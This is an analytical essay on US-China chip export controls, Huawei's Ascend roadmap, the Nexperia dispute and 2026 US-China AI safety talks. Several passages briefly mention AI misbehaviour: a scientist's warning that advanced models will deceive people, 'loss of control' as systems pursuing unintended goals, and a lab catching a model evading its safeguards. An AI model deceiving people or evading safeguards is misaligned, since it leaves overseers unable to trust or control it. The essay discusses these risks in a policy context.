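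Wang's headline came from the ministry's remark that Washington, in Pekingnology's translation, "has now taken the initiative to announce" that it would authorise H20 sales. The Chinese word, *zhudong*, covers both acting first and acting unprompted. In English, "taking the initiative" can sound like mild praise, but the headline's "on its own initiative" means that nobody asked. Trivium China's *China denies asking for Nvidia H20 chip approval* (2025) takes the word the same way but says only that the ministry was "implying" a unilateral decision, which is more exact. The spokesperson never said outright that the negotiators had left the H20 out, so Wang's subheading, that the deal "didn't include" the chip, is a fair reading but firmer than the text.

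The dates mostly support Beijing's account. Washington restricted the H20 in April, but Lutnick said the countermeasures discussed in London were a response to magnet delays after the Geneva talks in May, so the H20 restriction can't have been one of them. American officials may have added the chip later, or counted it as an inducement without Beijing's agreement. On 23 July Lutnick repeated that the US had offered the H20 in exchange for looser controls on magnets, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

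The spokesperson said more about Huawei than about the H20. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security had warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. It argued that Huawei's suppliers had probably made the chips illegally with American technology. Schneider (2025), in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, thinks TSMC almost certainly made them "under false pretenses". He also quotes a report that one Chinese data-centre firm promptly halted a small order, and that executives at ByteDance and Tencent feared American scrutiny if they adopted the chips.

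In April, Washington had stopped Chinese companies from buying the H20, an American chip. The May guidance understandably annoyed Beijing more, because Washington was now threatening those companies for using a Chinese chip. The ministry called the pretext unfounded and asked Washington to correct its "erroneous practices".

Beijing was therefore sensible to refuse to count the H20 as a concession. If it had accepted it as one, it would have owed something in return, and Washington wanted rare earths, China's strongest source of leverage. It would also have accepted that the US could ban a chip in April and demand something for its return in July. Lutnick's remark about addiction made it even harder for Beijing to show gratitude. The spokesperson didn't address the second American claim, that Huawei already made an equivalent, probably because confirming it would have supported Lutnick's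 reason for selling and denying it would have embarrassed Huawei. The ministry also never said that China wanted the chip, which left other officials free to discourage people from buying it.

### Discouraging the buyers

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, Fortune (2025) reported. In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors.

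The regulator's evidence was thin. Its notice described no actual flaw, and its best argument was a proposal in Congress to put trackers in future chips, which isn't evidence that the H20 has one. But a buyer does have some reason to worry about the next shipment when its supplier's government is debating remote controls.

The commercial threat was probably Beijing's larger worry. Ju Jiandong had argued in 2022 that second-best Chinese chips would never find buyers while better American ones stayed on sale, and the H20's return risked proving him right. Fortune (2025) similarly wrote that Washington could relax its curbs and hope China never invested in domestic alternatives. On the day of MOFCOM's statement, China Daily's *Goal of high-tech self-reliance unchanged* (2025) said Washington restricted high-end chips to dominate AI. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked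 to state television, said the H20 was neither advanced nor safe and reminded Chinese buyers that they could decline it.

That month regulators reportedly told Chinese companies to avoid the chip, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. In September Beijing restricted purchases of some other Nvidia processors, as Firstpost reported.

The policy was risky because China didn't have enough chips of its own. TrendForce, in the same report, judged that replacing American chips remained difficult. Harwit (2025), who is generally impressed by China's progress, wrote in August in *PRC Industrial Policy in the U.S.-China Semiconductor Chip Competition* that the country still depended on American AI chips. According to the business magazine CEO Insights Asia (2025), Huawei expected to make about 300,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2025 and 600,000 in 2026. Meeting those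 targets depends on SMIC, which has to make the chips without the newest foreign machines.

The Taipei Times pointed to very strong earnings at another domestic designer, Cambricon, whose customers include ByteDance, and to reports that Alibaba was testing new AI hardware. Buyers therefore had domestic alternatives, but the campaign asked AI developers to accept less compute now so that chipmakers would have customers later. DeepSeek reportedly split its work between Huawei chips for some models and Nvidia chips for the biggest, which suggests that a leading developer was willing to switch only partly.

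### Ren Zhengfei tells people not to worry

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had already said that "chip worries are unnecessary" in an interview that People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, put on its front page on 10 June. Table.Media's *Trade war* (2025) says the front page is normally reserved for senior officials. Three years earlier, in the memo that Pekingnology translated, Ren had told his staff to think only of survival.

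In Schneider's translation, Ren admitted that Huawei's individual chips were a generation behind American ones. He proposed using "mathematics to compensate for physics", by which he meant that better algorithms can get the same result from weaker hardware, much as DeepSeek's did. He also proposed wiring many chips into a cluster that works as one machine. He added that AI needs plenty of electricity and fast networks, and that China is strong in both. Caixin Global (2025) also highlighted his point that Chinese factories are adopting AI quickly. Ren thought the real bottlenecks were education and talent. Huawei was spending 180 billion yuan a year on research, a third of it on basic science with no targets.

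Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, and its total processing power rivals that of Nvidia's best system of the time, which used 72 chips. It also draws roughly four times the electricity, so the approach relies on China's power grid. Clustering compensates well for weaker chips but is poorly suited to a shortage, because each cluster needs about five times as many chips and it was doubtful how many Huawei could make.

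Schneider noticed that early in the interview Ren says his chips are a generation behind, and later he says their results match the state of the art. Clustering more or less reconciles the two statements. Schneider also warned that Huawei and Beijing had reason to play down their strength, so that Washington would think relaxing the controls was a minor step, while Huang had reason to exaggerate Huawei's strength so that he could sell in China.

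Huawei published more precise claims on 18 September, when Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, announced four new Ascend chips. According to Caixin Global (2025), each was to nearly double computing performance year over year. Each chip's TPP can be worked out from Huawei's own specifications:

| Chip | Planned release | Operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | already on sale | 800 trillion (16-bit) | 12,800 |
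| Ascend 950, two versions | 2026 | 1,000 trillion (8-bit) | 8,000 |
| Ascend 960 | late 2027 | 2,000 trillion (8-bit) | 16,000 |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | 4,000 trillion (8-bit) | 32,000 |

By this measure, the 950 is a step backwards from the 910C, which packs two processors together. The score doubles with each later chip, but Huawei doesn't overtake Nvidia's H100, which scores 15,832, until the 960, about five years after the H100 went on sale. The 950 has other attractions, mainly that Huawei said it would supply its own HBM, which it could no longer freely import. Xu also promised a cluster of 8,192 of these chips for late 2026, so Huawei's product plan now relied on Ren's remedy of clustering chips.

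On 23 July Lutnick pitched the H20 as comparable to Huawei's best chip, the 910C. That is fair for running finished models, since the H20 has somewhat faster memory and Nvidia's software. But the 910C's TPP is more than five times the H20's, which makes the comparison badly wrong for training new models.

### Nexperia and the October bargain

Pekingnology's biggest chip story of the autumn was about Nexperia, which makes no AI chips. On Sunday 12 October its Chinese parent, Wingtech, told the Shanghai stock exchange that the Dutch government had frozen changes to Nexperia's business and that a court had suspended its Chinese chief executive. Wang found nothing about it in the English-language press and published Pekingnology's *Dutch govt accused of freezing operations of Chinese semiconductor giant's chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) that day. He included a furious company statement that soon disappeared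 from Wingtech's account. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, later credited the newsletter with preserving it.

In that statement Wingtech blamed geopolitical bias, and Wang called the affair a management coup. Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) reported at the end of the month that the chief executive had planned to ship machines out of Germany and Britain and move patents to China. China Daily instead emphasized an American rule of 29 September, one day before the Dutch acted, that extended sanctions to the majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, including Nexperia. Both the plan and the rule probably mattered. The court's ruling outlasted the Dutch minister's order, and Nexperia (2025) said in November that the chief executive remained suspended.

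Beijing had meanwhile copied the US, which had long claimed authority over foreign chips made with its technology. On 9 October MOFCOM announced that exporters, including foreign ones, would need its approval to sell goods containing even traces of certain Chinese rare earths. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the rule covered chip and AI equipment made outside China. MOFCOM nonetheless accused Washington of a "double standard", saying the American control list had over 3,000 items and China's about 900.

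Wang covered the row in Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"*, mainly to report that the ministry insisted it had warned Washington beforehand. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had flatly denied this. Wang gave both versions and complained that Chinese official messages are too vague, but the only explanation he offered for the contradiction was that somebody in Washington had failed to tell Greer.

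Under a deal made on 30 October, China suspended the October controls for a year and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for the same period, according to China Briefing's *How Will China’s Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025). Beijing was evidently willing to bargain over technology controls when it had something new to trade. China kept its April controls on seven rare earths, so American buyers still needed Chinese licences for those.

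## 2026: AI talks, new controls and the pace of Chinese AI

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China if the US government took 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule allowing it to consider such sales case by case. A chip qualified if its TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 met both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, which Beijing had spent much of 2025 discouraging companies from buying.

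### The H200 finds few takers

China was slow to buy the better chip too. Washington had approved sales of up to 75,000 chips each to about ten Chinese companies, according to an analysis of the May 2026 summit from Fudan University in Shanghai. But *How A.I. Was the Elephant in the Room at the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) reports that no chips had reached China by then. Beijing had encouraged companies to use domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, and the companies were delaying their purchases.

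They were passing up a lot of compute. Ten full allowances would have totaled 750,000 chips, with about 1.5 times the combined TPP of the 600,000 Ascend 910Cs Huawei hoped to make in 2026. Huawei couldn't fill the gap. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that it could not make enough AI computing equipment for the domestic market.

Access to chips abroad may be part of the explanation. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, found that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on foreign Blackwell-class hardware, which they reach through offshore partners. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after the H200. People at the conference put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and one called them "less than H100". A developer that can rent Blackwells abroad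 has less need of an H200 at home, so Beijing could protect Huawei's market without depriving the leading labs of computing power.

### Two summits and a list of conditions

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's most important achievements. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two governments had not talked directly about AI safety for two years. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found that the summit produced no joint statement, project or set of rules on AI.

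Washington had changed its mind about AI talks with Beijing. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy under Biden, recalls that the administration had to push a reluctant Beijing to discuss AI safety. Senior Trump officials then mocked the idea. Gewirtz links their change of heart to Mythos, an Anthropic model that persuaded them that dangerous capabilities already existed.

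At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi Jinping called for more global efforts to guide AI and criticised American curbs on sharing technology, PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reported. He also mentioned AI "loss of control" in the speech. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists hosted at Stanford, could find no earlier mention of it by him. One contributor doubted that he was using the term as AI safety researchers do, to mean systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend.

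Two of Pekingnology's summer headlines concerned a different American complaint, that China gets its technology easily from others. "Feng Kaidong: the myth of China's easy technology grab" ran around July. Feng studies innovation at Peking University, and the headline fits Yin Li's account of how little China's chip industry learned from imported production lines. In August the newsletter relayed a report that ByteDance had banned distilling rivals' models as early as 2023, and that American regulators' concerns were not the reason. Distilling means training a model on another model's answers, which can transfer some of the stronger model's ability with much less computing. Because it is one way around a chip shortage, American officials and companies have reason to watch for it. The headline corrects a foreign interpretation, but the ban's effect depends on how well ByteDance enforces it.

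On 30 August Beijing set terms for the AI talks through Yuyuan Tantian, the state-television account that had told Chinese buyers a year earlier that they could decline the H20. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the post said the United States must prove that its own AI companies follow the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before "substantive" discussion could begin. The post also accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. Asking for equal rules is reasonable, but making them a precondition gave Beijing an easy way to put off any commitment of its own.

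Two weeks later, China's minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported both the essay and Beijing's refusal to slow down. Chinese leaders are evidently worried about AI, but a government that fears for its political control may want to supervise AI companies more tightly and still want them to move quickly.

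Before Xi travelled to the United States in late September, Pekingnology ran Henry Huiyao Wang's "AI Has Accelerated to a Dangerous Breaking Point; China-US Cooperation is a Must". The headline is more alarming than anything in the minister's list, and its call for cooperation fits CCG's usual preference for engagement.

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, gave the fullest account of what the summit achieved on AI. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports him saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the visit, planned another round for November and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. Xie wanted the countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and described the contest as a race in which each catches up with the other. He had every reason to make the visit sound productive, but the incident channel is at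 least a specific arrangement that either government could use.

Pekingnology's "China Signals What It Wants From the Next China-U.S. AI Talks" dates from the same autumn. A later column by Henry Huiyao Wang has a headline calling for talks that keep "both tech and business" safe, linking two subjects that many Americans want to keep separate.

### New controls and a large compute gap

Both governments added controls despite the friendlier language. On 16 October China published a draft list of restricted technologies, and in November the United States issued new rules on buyers in third countries. Asia Society had noted press reports in the summer that Beijing was considering restricting exports of advanced Chinese models, although the heads of Chinese labs said nobody had pressed them to stop releasing their models openly.

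The American rules matter because they could make it harder for Chinese developers to rent Blackwells abroad. The leading labs would then depend more on the chips they can buy in China, and turning down the H200 would hurt them more.

In early November, the research group Epoch AI estimated how far behind China's domestic chip supply is. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* compares Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Horinger has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity for the same work. Huawei showed its new cluster, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the Shanghai conference, but a working design does not relieve the chip shortage.

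The comparison suggests that no Chinese developer could train a model at home on anything near the scale possible in Tennessee. It does not show that China as a whole has 7 per cent of America's compute, because it covers only two sites and leaves out the compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Eric Xu's case for speeding up

Xu drew a surprising conclusion from that gap when he spoke to reporters on 17 September at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai. AI safety was prominent in the American news that week. OpenAI had just promised to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and executives including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development so that safeguards could catch up.

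In Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), Xu said American developers have so much computing power that "maybe only they themselves know" how advanced their models are. They may therefore perceive a type of risk that developers in China cannot, he said, and Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they too can feel the risks. He added that developers had to balance driving AI forward with managing its dangers.

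Xu suggested, with a "maybe" at nearly every step, that people in China lacked the experience to judge the American warnings. He didn't call the warnings false or self-serving. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab had made a similar point to the Wall Street Journal. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) quotes her view that people in American labs "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier.

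Xu's argument is weakest where it moves from ignorance of the dangers to the need for speed. If American labs have met dangers that Chinese labs have not, Chinese developers could study the American reports, ask for more detail, or test their own models for early signs. Xu gave no reason why they had to reproduce the danger first. His approach also works only if developers notice the risk in time to act, and a company that has just accelerated would struggle to stop.

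The faster development Xu advised would bring Huawei more orders, since it is the main domestic supplier in a Chinese AI chip market that Reuters values at $50 billion. Commercial interest can't fully explain his advice, though, because Huawei already had more orders than it could fill. Xu may simply believe what he said. Huawei also has some reason to play down Chinese strength while Washington is deciding what to restrict. Schneider gave the same warning about Ren's remarks in 2025.

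Huawei also considers safety. It expects as many as 900 billion AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, to be active by 2035, and it names their security and privacy as crucial technologies. A supplier can hope to solve those problems through engineering, whereas Amodei called for a slowdown because he worried that the engineering was falling behind.

Headlines on Xu's remarks differed in emphasis. Reuters led with his view that Chinese AI is too weak to reveal frontier risks, and Stan's headline quoted the call to speed up. Pekingnology's headline was that China "May Come to Share U.S. AI Risk Concerns" once its technology is more advanced. This is a fair inference from his words, and the most reassuring one. A foreigner who saw only that headline would learn that the two countries might converge, but not that Xu's way of getting there was for China to go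 faster.

A second Huawei headline in the newsletter that September, "Huawei assumes AI may be the last technological revolution of human society: Guo Ping", is in some tension with it. Guo, a former rotating chairman, now heads the company's supervisory board. Anyone who assumes AI may be the last such revolution has a strong reason to avoid coming second, whatever the risks.

### Does concern follow capability?

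The American record gives Xu some support. According to Gewirtz, officials who had laughed at AI safety took it seriously once they saw what Mythos could do. The United States already led in AI when they were dismissing the issue, so the lead alone hadn't worried them. A vivid demonstration changed their minds, and such a demonstration could in principle take place in someone else's lab.

Several senior Chinese scientists have warned about the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and calling for attention to existential risks. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. MIRI, an American institute that has warned about superhuman AI for decades, was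 looking for encouraging signs, and a few scientists don't set national policy. Even so, their statements show that people can reach this concern by reasoning about where the technology is going.

In the spring Pekingnology covered a conversation between Senator Bernie Sanders and two Chinese AI researchers about safety cooperation. It later translated an interview with Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who helps lead the same Chinese AI safety association as Yao and Zeng. Xue says that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop large frontier models. If he is right, an agreement between the two countries would cover most of the danger, and any American slowdown would be hard to sustain unless China joined it.

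So Xu's claim is too strong when applied to individuals. It may be true of companies and governments, which usually need more than an argument to accept a disadvantage. If so, it leads to an awkward conclusion about export controls that neither Xu nor Qian draws.

Suppose American developers meet a serious danger first, and Chinese developers meet it only when their models reach the same level. Controls that hold China back lengthen the time in between, when the Americans want to slow down and the Chinese see no reason to. This creates an unpleasant race dynamic in which the country that understands the danger loses part of its lead every month it shows restraint.

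Lifting the controls would shorten the wait, but Chinese developers would train larger models sooner, and American developers, with a smaller lead, would feel less able to pause. Both countries would reach the dangerous level with less safety work done, and a shared fear that came only then would be of little use.

How much this matters depends on how long the controls delay Chinese AI. If Chinese models trail American ones by a few months, the controls reduce shared concern only slightly but also gain little time. A delay of several years would make both effects large. Horinger suggests that the gap in domestic compute is very wide, while the use of Blackwells abroad suggests that the gap in models is narrower. On that evidence, the dilemma is real but probably milder than the hardware figures imply. It would get worse if the new American rules cut off the offshore supply.

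### Whether to put chips on the table

Americans who favour talks disagree about what to do with the controls in the meantime. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, takes the hardest line. Before the summit, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate about AI safety in good faith. He wanted a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure on export controls", which he thought was the only way to change Beijing's calculation. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he is suspicious because he believes China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it close the gap.

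McGuire implies that if China falls further behind, it will become more willing to accept limits because it is losing, while Xu implies that it will become less worried because its models will be too weak to frighten anyone. Both could be true, since a government can sign an agreement to restrain a rival without sharing the rival's fears. Beijing has so far refused to slow down despite being behind, which counts against McGuire. He could fairly answer that nobody has yet tried maximum pressure, since Washington approved the H200 and left the offshore route open for most of the year.

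Domino Theory also reports that other experts think a safety dialogue requires looser controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes part of this case, arguing that American efforts to slow Chinese AI have fed a contest that has held back an international safety framework. A government that believes its rival wants to keep it weak will naturally suspect a proposal to slow down. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, listed access to technology and easier export controls among the issues China "truly cares about". He expected no American compromise on them and predicted that the September talks would yield "toothless risk management clauses".

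The Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects any trade of chips for safety commitments. It also says China has begun to invest more in AI safety anyway, which is a reason to think Washington needn't offer chips. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. This is also evidence against Xu, because a Chinese lab could apparently look for the most serious risks with the models it had.

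Trading chips for safety also has a more practical problem. When Washington offered the H200, Chinese companies hardly took it up, and in 2025 Beijing had likewise refused to count the H20 as a concession. A government that is steering its companies towards Huawei won't concede much for the right to buy Nvidia's older products. A serious offer would probably have to include the newest chips or the machines that make them, which Washington is least willing to sell.

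Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would keep export controls out of the talks. It expects less from the talks than McGuire, who hopes for agreements that constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. Brookings objects that McGuire's approach treats the dialogue as arms control. It also considers the industry analyst Paul Triolo's hope for agreed red lines on issues such as cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft too ambitious. The Center for American Progress wanted the September session to go further and begin discussing how both countries could moderate the speed of AI development.

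The incident channel falls well short of that, but it addresses the delay in concern without transferring any chips. If an American lab catches a model evading its safeguards, a detailed report could reach Chinese officials long before a Chinese model does the same. For this to work, American companies would have to disclose embarrassing failures to a rival, with enough detail to be convincing but not enough to show how to build the capability. Chinese officials would also have to believe that the report wasn't a ploy to slow them down. Informal meetings may help persuade them. A column in Jewish World Review counted a dozen such discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023 and called for many more.
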